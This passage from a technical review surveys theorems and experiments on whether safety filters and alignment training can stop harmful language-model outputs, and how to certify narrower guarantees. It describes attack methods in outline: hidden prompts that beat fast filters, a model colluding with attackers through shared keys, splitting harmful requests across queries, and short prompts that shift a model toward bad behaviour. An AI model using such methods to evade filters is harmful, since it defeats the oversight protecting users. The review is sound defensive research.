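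They accept that this model is contrived but give two reasons to take the result seriously. First, weaknesses that looked artificial in cryptography have later caused real losses, including the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. Second, an outside body that can't inspect a model's internals would need a filter that works for any model. The second reason is good for a regulator but weaker for a company that trained the model. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), also cites a later attack that was based on their idea and worked against several commercial chatbots. So ordinary models can have a related weakness, though the theorem doesn't prove that they all do.

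### How fast is too fast?

In the formal theorem, the model takes about $t$ steps per token, and the filter is limited to fewer than about $t^c$ steps, where $c$ is some constant between 0 and 1. If $t$ is $10^{12}$ and $c=0.5$, then ignoring constant factors, the theorem covers filters that take up to about a million steps, a millionth of the model's computation. If $c=0.9$, it covers filters that use up to about 6% of the model's computation. For any $c$ below 1, a filter that always gets a fixed share of the model's computation, even 1%, exceeds the limit once $t$ is large enough.

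Ball and colleagues nevertheless conclude in the conference version that "resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability". The theorem as stated doesn't support this. It would come closer with the stronger assumption that solving the puzzle takes nearly all of the $t$ steps. Ball and colleagues are right that filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because large ones add delay and cost.

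Ball and colleagues prove that even a filter slower than the model can fail. If the model cooperates with attackers, by sharing a secret key with them or publishing a public key, the disguised prompts can defeat every filter that runs in polynomial time. These theorems need weaker cryptographic assumptions but assume a more hostile model.

For filters that read outputs, Ball and colleagues prove that there exist a model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can separate harmful outputs from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof constructs the measure of harm as well as the model, and evaluating the harm takes far more computation than the filter has. A business plan whose bad effects appear years later could fit this description, but a response that openly gives dangerous instructions doesn't. They note that an output filter is trivial to build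 when harm is easy to recognise.

That leaves a defence even against the model in their main theorem. That model responds to a sealed request in almost the same way as the original model responds to the open request, so an output filter that catches one response should catch the other. The theorems also cover only filters outside the model. The probe in Anthropic's newest system reads the main model's internal activations, so it can use computation the model has already done.

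### Harm that no single output contains

A filter can classify every text correctly and still fail to prevent harm. Glukhov and colleagues describe users who ask for the parts of something harmful in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. Each part is ordinary and permitted, and a filter that judges one output at a time has no access to the other parts or to the plan that connects them. In principle, two permitted responses are enough to leak any text, because each choice between them conveys one bit. A text of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 8,000 queries.

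How much this matters depends on what the user already knows. As Glukhov and colleagues point out, a model that supplies the letters of the alphabet doesn't help someone who would need the forbidden text to arrange them. The risk is greater when the parts are hard to produce and easy to combine. They conclude that providers should treat this as a computer security problem, and use access controls and user monitoring as well as classifiers. A provider could also allow only pre-approved inputs and outputs and check every combination, but this would take a lot of work and make the model much less useful.

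Their other theorem concerns coded outputs. Suppose that a text counts as forbidden whenever the recipient can decode it into a forbidden text, and that the filter has no information about which codes the recipient knows. Then the policy must forbid everything or nothing. If it permitted one text and forbade another, the recipient might know a code that swaps the two and could decode the permitted text into the forbidden one, so the policy would have to forbid both.

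This result depends mostly on its definition of forbidden text. Under that definition, the word "yes" would be forbidden if a user might have a codebook in which it stands for a dangerous recipe, even though the user would then already have the recipe. Amer and colleagues explain that their own theorem doesn't hold for outputs of limited length because it uses a fixed set of forbidden texts, while Glukhov and colleagues' theorem can because its set depends on what the recipient can decode. Glukhov and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the filter reads only the output. They acknowledge that it doesn't cover filters that also read the prompt, where a request to use a code might be visible.

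### Behaviour that training makes rare

Developers also train the language model itself to avoid harmful responses. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether it is enough to make such responses very unlikely. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one,

$$P=w\,P_{\text{bad}}+(1-w)\,P_{\text{good}},$$

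where $w$ is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. A prompt changes the weights in the way that evidence changes a belief. If a text is much more likely under the bad component, the model that reads it moves towards that component.

Suppose that each sentence of such a prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by about $e^d$. After $n$ sentences, the odds have grown from about $w$ to about $w\,e^{dn}$, so the bad component takes over when $n$ is about $\ln(1/w)/d$. The full theorem guarantees that a prompt of

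$$\frac1d\left(\ln\frac1w+\ln\frac1\epsilon+\ln4\right)$$

sentences brings the model's average behaviour score, on a scale from −1 to 1, to within $\epsilon$ of the bad component's level.

The first term grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$, so shrinking $w$ helps the defender little. Reducing $w$ from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the term, from 2.8 to 5.5 sentences if $d=5$. Generating 1,000 responses and keeping the best-behaved one adds 1.4 sentences. A preset instruction to behave well lengthens the required prompt roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for the good component, so the user has to supply more text. Wolf and colleagues call it a "silver lining" that limits on prompt length could protect a model if $w$ is small enough.

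Nobody can extract the real components of a model, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in. For models in the Llama family, they estimated that $\ln(1/w)$ is between 18 and 30 and $d$ is between 5 and 20. In a test on Llama 2 13B, the predicted length was about three sentences, close to what they observed. A limit that short would make a chatbot almost useless. However, the tests concerned traits such as agreeableness, which may behave differently from the ability to give dangerous instructions.

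The proof requires the model to be a mixture of a good component and a bad one, where the bad one behaves badly after every prompt and always remains distinguishable from the good one. A small chance of bad behaviour is not enough. If a model gave a harmful response once in a billion times whatever the prompt, training would have made harm rare without removing it, and no prompt could make it more likely. Wolf and colleagues leave it to later work to establish whether real models are mixtures of this kind.

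Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that training which only changes the probabilities of outputs leaves every harmful output possible, and that a filter with limited computation may not block them all. In their experiments on several models, the rate of harmful outputs fell as the filters were allowed more queries, then levelled off above zero. They measured harm by keywords, which can count a refusal as harmful if it repeats an alarming word, so the plateau may come partly from the measure. A plateau over the query budgets they tried also doesn't prove that a better filter would level off above zero.

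### What this means for the equilibrium theorems

None of these results contradicts the theorems about equilibria. The theorems for DuoGuard and for language-model defenders assume finitely many texts, so every policy is decidable. They also use the tabular setting, which puts no limit on a filter's computation, so a filter could recognise all of the disguised prompts in Ball and colleagues' theorem.

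A realistic game would allow only filters fast enough to use. Suppose the operator chooses among a finite number of fast filters, half of all prompts are harmful, and the attacker can use the disguised prompts. By von Neumann's theorem, an equilibrium in mixed strategies still exists. But no fast filter can do much better than chance on the disguised prompts, so the value of this game is an error rate of about 50%. Training could therefore converge exactly to the equilibrium and still produce a filter that does no better than chance against this attacker.

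A filter with as much computation as the model could open the sealed instructions too, so the main theorem doesn't apply to it. Ball and colleagues object that its owner would then have to make the filter itself safe, and might as well use it in place of the model. This objection is weaker if the filter only has to return a verdict, because such a filter is easier to constrain than a general-purpose assistant, but the extra computation would still be expensive.

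A language model that defends itself has an advantage over a fast filter because it can refuse any instructions it can decode. The safety theorem for Self-RedTeam therefore still holds, though "safe" in the theorem means safe according to the judge.

Combining outputs is a problem for all of these games, since a filter could reach an equilibrium with no errors and still pass every part of a harmful whole. Treating a user's entire history as a single text would fix the definition, but attackers can spread their requests over several accounts.

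Wolf and colleagues' result applies most directly to defenders trained with a penalty for departing from a reference model. At AdvGame's equilibrium, with $\beta=0.1$ and a reward difference of 1, training cuts the odds of a harmful response to any given prompt by a factor of $e^{10}$. If the reference model is a mixture of the kind Wolf and colleagues describe, with $d=5$, an attacker can cancel that factor by adding two sentences to the prompt. With $\beta=0.01$, the factor is $e^{100}$ and the attacker needs 20 sentences.

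## Which weaker guarantees can be given?

None of the theorems so far shows that a real filter will catch every harmful text, and some show that certain kinds of filter can't. Narrower guarantees are possible. Some cover every text in a precisely defined set, some cover most texts from a fixed source, and some cover only average performance over a long contest.

### Every text in a defined set

A certificate is a proof that a filter gives the right verdict on every text in some set, without anyone having to test them all. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave an early one in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* for erase-and-check, a defense against attacks that add tokens to a harmful request, as GCG does. Erase-and-check runs an ordinary filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. It flags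 the prompt if the filter flags any version.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful request $P$, and an attacker adds a string $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens to the end. One of the shortened versions is then exactly $P$, so the method flags the altered prompt too. For any source $H$ of harmful requests, this gives

$$\Pr_{P\sim H}[\text{erase-and-check flags }P+\alpha]\;\ge\;\Pr_{P\sim H}[\text{the filter flags }P]\qquad\text{whenever }|\alpha|\le d.$$

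The attacker may know everything about the filter and choose a different string for each request. Measuring how often the filter catches plain harmful requests is enough to find the certified detection rate, which was 92% on 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task. Without erase-and-check, GCG cut the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero by adding only 12 tokens.

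Each extra version checked adds another chance of a false alarm. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" looks more harmful without its last word. To limit false alarms, Kumar and colleagues included shortened safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data, and the method then passed about 98% of safe prompts. The amount of computation depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table shows the number of versions to check for a 100-token prompt with up to 20 added tokens.

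| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Anywhere, not necessarily together | more than $10^{20}$ |

In the last case, allowing for just six added tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

The certificate guarantees that adding up to $d$ tokens won't hide a request that the filter already catches. It doesn't cover an attacker who replaces a word, translates the request or turns it into a story.

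Some certificates do allow replaced words. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine a model's verdicts on many copies of a prompt, each with random tokens removed. The counting behind this kind of certificate is simple. If an attacker replaces $k$ of $n$ tokens and each copy keeps $m$ tokens, the chance that a copy contains none of the replacements is

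$$\binom{n-k}{m}\Big/\binom{n}{m}.$$

With $n=100$, $m=10$ and $k=5$, this is 58%, so the attacker can change at most 42% of the votes. If more than 92% of the copies of the original request led to a flag, a majority will still do so after the attack. But each copy in this example keeps only a tenth of the text, so it is hard to judge. Cheng and colleagues therefore train the model to handle the gaps. In their tests on Llama 3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, with a utility score of 94.1% on harmless requests.

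A certificate can also depend on an assumption about how attacks behave. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) examines SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that alters random characters in the prompt. SmoothLLM's original certificate holds only if an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters have changed. In tests with GCG and PAIR, the attacks' success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, instead of dropping suddenly to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ once $k$ or more characters have changed. This assumption is more realistic, but the guarantee covers only attacks that behave like those tested.

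### Certifying regions inside a classifier

Most disguises are harder to describe than added or replaced tokens. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) therefore certify regions inside the classifier instead of sets of texts. Their classifiers turn each text into a list of numbers $x$, its internal representation, and the last layer converts this list into a score,

$$f(x)=\sigma(w^{T}x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

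They ran 10,000 known toxic texts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting representations. The box passes if every point in it scores above the classifier's threshold.

Checking one corner is enough. Since $\sigma$ always rises with its input, the lowest score is where the weighted sum is lowest. If the box lets each coordinate $x_i$ range from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the lowest sum is

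$$z_{\min}=\sum_i\min(w_il_i,\,w_iu_i)+b.$$

For example, two coordinates might have weights 2 and −1, with $b=0$. If $x_1$ ranges from 1 to 3 and $x_2$ from 0 to 1, the lowest sum is $2-1=1$, which gives a lowest score of 0.73, so the box passes at a threshold of 0.5. If $x_2$ can reach 3, the lowest sum is $2-3=-1$, which gives a score of 0.27, so the box fails.

Kezins and colleagues built classifiers from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. All three failed, both with a single box and with separate boxes around clusters of similar texts. The single boxes could be ruled out without the calculation, because each classifier gave at least one of the 10,000 toxic texts a score near zero, and a box that contains a missed text can't pass.

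They also fitted bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the representations and calculated how much of each distribution scores above a threshold. The table shows this certified share at two thresholds. One gives the best balance between misses and false alarms on 200 test texts, and the other is just low enough to catch all 100 harmful ones. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same.

| Classifier | Certified share, balanced threshold | Harmful test texts caught, balanced threshold | Certified share, lower threshold | Lowest score of a known toxic text |
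|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 86 of 100 | 100% | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85 of 100 | 98% | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100 of 100 | 80% | 0.003 |

These shares describe the fitted distribution, not real texts. At BERT's lower threshold of 0.13, the certified share is 100%, yet one of the texts used to fit the distribution scored only 0.070. At that threshold BERT also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless test texts.

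The opposite problem is that a certified region may contain hardly any real texts, because most points in the space of representations don't correspond to any text. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call this the embedding gap and measure its effect on a classifier that recognises medical questions. They drew a tiny cube around the representation of each of 989 questions and could certify 97.86% of the cubes. But when they generated 11,209 variations of the questions, only 10 fell inside any cube. Cubes ten times as wide contained 3,194 of the variations, but they could certify only 5% of those cubes. Regions drawn around several rewordings of the same sentence did better on both measures.

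A region can also contain the wrong texts. In one of their examples, the region is meant for questions about whether the user is talking to a human. If the representation of "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" falls inside it, the certificate guarantees a wrong answer.

Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only the classifier's last layer and that they can't turn a failing point back into a text. An operator would learn from a certificate that the classifier flags any text whose representation falls in the region, but the score for that text would show the same thing. An attacker needs a harmful text whose representation falls outside the region, and there may be many. The single box for Llama-3.1-8B contained the representations of only 23% of the harmful texts that the researchers had held out when drawing it.

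### Most texts from a fixed source

Ordinary testing gives a guarantee about real texts, but only about most of them. Suppose a filter catches all of 3,000 harmful texts drawn independently from some source. If its true miss rate on that source is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx0.1\%.$$

A filter with a miss rate above about 0.1% would get through 3,000 tests without a failure less than 5% of the time, so an operator who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 0.1%. Since $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, the bound after $n$ tests without a failure is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. With one failure in 3,000 tests, the bound rises to 0.16%.

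Stronger claims require many more tests. Bounding the miss rate at one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Even with the miss rate bounded at 0.1%, a filter that receives a million harmful requests of the tested kind could miss 1,000 of them.

The bound doesn't cover texts from another source, such as an attacker. The tests must also be independent. If the 3,000 texts are rewordings of 30 requests, and the filter treats all rewordings of a request alike, the operator has run only 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 10%. The operator must also fix the threshold before the test. The Llama classifier's 100 out of 100 in the table above doesn't count as such a test, because the researchers chose the threshold using those same texts. If the judge detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles.

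The same arithmetic applies to the measurements behind a certificate. Kumar and colleagues' certified rate of 100% with DistilBERT comes from 120 requests, so the miss rate on new requests of the same kind could be as high as 2.5%.

Developers typically test with hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to close this gap by estimating the probability $q$ that each test prompt leads to a harmful response, rather than recording only whether it did. They convert $q$, which may be tiny, to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log q)$. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above $\psi$ falls roughly in a straight line as $\psi$ rises. A line fitted to the ten highest scores therefore predicts how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger sample.

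Forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. They are useful for planning but are not guarantees, and they assume that the later prompts come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A labelled sample can also set the threshold. *CORA* (2026) does this for software agents that operate mobile apps. A model gives each planned action a risk score, and the agent goes ahead only if the score is at most $\tau$. For $n$ labelled actions, let $L_i(\tau)$ be 1 if action $i$ is harmful and would go ahead, and 0 otherwise. The method picks the highest $\tau$ for which

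$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\tau)\Big)\le\alpha.$$

If new actions come from the same source as the sample, the expected share of new actions that are both harmful and allowed is at most $\alpha$. With 999 labelled actions and $\alpha=1\%$, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful actions in the sample.

This bound holds on average over possible samples, so an unlucky sample can lead to a threshold that is too loose. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter version that keeps the risk below the target for all but a fraction $\delta$ of samples. It requires a more cautious threshold and, typically, a larger sample. With $\delta=5\%$ and an exact binomial calculation, the number of harmful actions allowed in the example falls from nine to four.

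Both versions work with any scoring model, including a bad one. If harmful and harmless actions get similar scores, meeting the target may require blocking most of the harmless ones too.

### Learning to resist a known set of changes

The bounds above apply to a finished filter. Learning theory also covers how many training examples are needed to get a good one. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) answer this for an attacker who can turn an example $x$ into anything in a fixed set $\mathcal{U}(x)$, such as all versions of $x$ with up to five typing errors. A good filter here has a low robust error, which is the probability that a new example from the training source has some permitted version that the filter gets wrong.

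The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, it is about the number of features. Montasser and colleagues prove that every class with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever $\mathcal{U}$ is, but the learner sometimes has to output a classifier from outside the class, such as a majority vote.

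Their counterexample shows why. All examples have the same correct label, and each classifier in the class mislabels altered versions of some examples. No two classifiers mislabel the same altered version. One of the classifiers is robust on every example that can occur, but a learner that has seen only some of those examples can't tell which one. For any number of training examples, there is a class of this kind for which any learner that must pick one classifier from the class has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A majority vote of any three of these classifiers would be right on every text, because at most one of the three is wrong on any text.

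In general, the learner trains many classifiers, each robust on a small subset of the training data. It combines them so that more than half are right on every permitted version of every training example. Only a few training examples determine the final vote, which limits overfitting, so the vote also works on new examples.

The number of examples this takes can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. For linear classifiers, it grows roughly with the square of the VC dimension. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a linear filter with 1,000 features would need 100 million examples for a robust error of 1%, compared with 100,000 for the same error without an attacker. This is an upper bound, so fewer may be enough.

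Adversarial training usually produces a single filter, and the theorem is a reason to consider combining several. An operator could conclude that the combined filter resists every permitted change to most new texts from the same source as the training data. Someone has to define the permitted changes first, as with Meunier and colleagues' existence theorem.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar texts

If a filter is allowed to reject texts instead of classifying them, a guarantee for it doesn't need a list of the changes an attacker may make. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let the attacker submit any texts. The learner first trains a classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled examples. The attacker, who knows $h$ and the training data, then takes a batch of $n$ ordinary texts and replaces any number of them. The learner sees the whole unlabelled batch before deciding which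 texts to classify and which to reject.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for another classifier in the class that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many texts in the batch. It rejects the texts on which the two disagree, then repeats the search on the rest. It stops when no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, which takes at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. If the class has VC dimension $d$ and

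$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta},$$

then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the filter misclassifies at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch. It would also reject at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the ordinary texts that the attacker started with.

The proof assumes that the correct labelling rule belongs to the class. That rule agrees with $h$ on the training data, so if $h$ were wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, the algorithm could have used the rule to reject more texts and wouldn't have stopped. The algorithm rejects few ordinary texts because it never rejects a training example, and ordinary texts come from the same source.

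Seeing the whole batch matters because an attacker may send the same misclassified text thousands of times, and the algorithm can reject it for being repeated even though a single copy looks normal. In an experiment with handwritten letters, a simple version of the method rejected mostly repeated examples, or capital letters when the training data had only lower-case ones.

For a filter with $d=1{,}000$, an error bound of $\varepsilon=5\%$ requires about 20 million labelled examples and a batch of the same size. This bound is weak if harmful requests are rare, because the 5% is a share of all traffic. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the filter could miss every one and still meet the bound. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 1 in 10,000 would require about 9 trillion examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can avoid growth of order $d/\varepsilon^2$ for every class.

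The theorem also assumes that the definition of harm stays the same. Disputed labels weaken the guarantee further. If even the best classifier in the class is wrong on a fraction $\eta$ of examples, no method can guarantee rates of error and rejection below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is 10% when $\eta$ is 1%.

Rejecting an attacker's text is as good as blocking it, but the filter also rejects harmless requests that are unfamiliar. The theorem limits rejections only for traffic that resembles the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that rejections could affect some groups more than others, for example those with little training data.

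### The average over a long contest

The no-regret theorem described earlier guarantees that an operator who reweights a list of filters after every round will do almost as well on average as the best single filter on the list, whatever attackers do. With ten filters, the operator's average is within 15 percentage points of the best filter's after a year of weekly updates, and within 6 after a year of daily updates.

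The method needs accurate catch rates, which are hard to get because some harmful texts get through unnoticed. Even the best filter on the list may be poor. The average also hides bad periods, since a week in which every attack succeeds lowers the yearly catch rate by at most two percentage points. Such a week may be acceptable for a spam filter but not for one that screens requests about biological weapons.

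In practice, retraining produces new filters instead of reweighting old ones, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. The effects of retraining have been measured well in the board game Go. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) started from KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human but loses to an attacker trained to exploit one of its blind spots. For nine rounds, they alternated between training the program against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved program.

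The final program beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, losing only a few per cent of games. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the program, won 81% of games against it. The new attack exploited the same general weakness in a different form. Retraining made attacks harder when the program had more time to search for each move. The last attacker in the series won 42% of games against the program at its highest search setting.

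A Go program should be easier to defend than a chatbot because the rules never change, the winner is never in dispute, and each turn allows a limited number of moves. An operator who retrains a filter regularly can therefore expect it to stop known attacks and perhaps make new ones harder, but defeating all past attackers isn't evidence that the filter is safe against the next one.

### Measuring what an attacker could gain

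Exploitability measures how much worse a player does against a best response than at equilibrium. If $x$ is the operator's mixture of filters in the small game from the first section, its exploitability is

$$V-\min_y x^{T}\!A\,y.$$

An even split between the two filters guarantees a catch rate of 55%, and the value of the game is 63.3%, so the split's exploitability is 8.3 points. A tester who tried only plain wording would measure a catch rate of 70% and find no weakness.

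Nobody can compute the best response in large games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) freeze one player and train an opponent against it. The trained opponent can't do better than the best response, so its result is only a lower bound on exploitability. They tested the method in a large version of poker against simple strategies whose exploitability is known. Against a player who always calls, the trained opponent won 1.61 units per game, 69% of the best response's 2.33, while a hand-designed poker method won 99%. Against a player who chooses at random, the trained opponent won 99% of the best response's winnings and the hand-designed method won 65%. Testers should therefore use several kinds of attacker and report the highest result.

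The value of the game is usually unknown for a real filter, so testers can't calculate the filter's exploitability directly. But they can train a new attacker against the frozen filter, as suggested earlier for DuoGuard. The new attacker's success rate is a lower bound on the best attacker's, and its gain over the attacker used in training is a lower bound on the Nash gap. If the new attacker gains nothing, either the filter is near equilibrium or the attacker's training failed. Testers can't use the rule of three to tell which, because 3,000 failed attempts bound the success rate only for that attacker.

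Exploitability also doesn't show how hard the weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training the attacker needs. This measure makes the Go result informative, because an attacker with a twentieth of the program's computing budget could defeat it, even though the program could beat almost anyone else.
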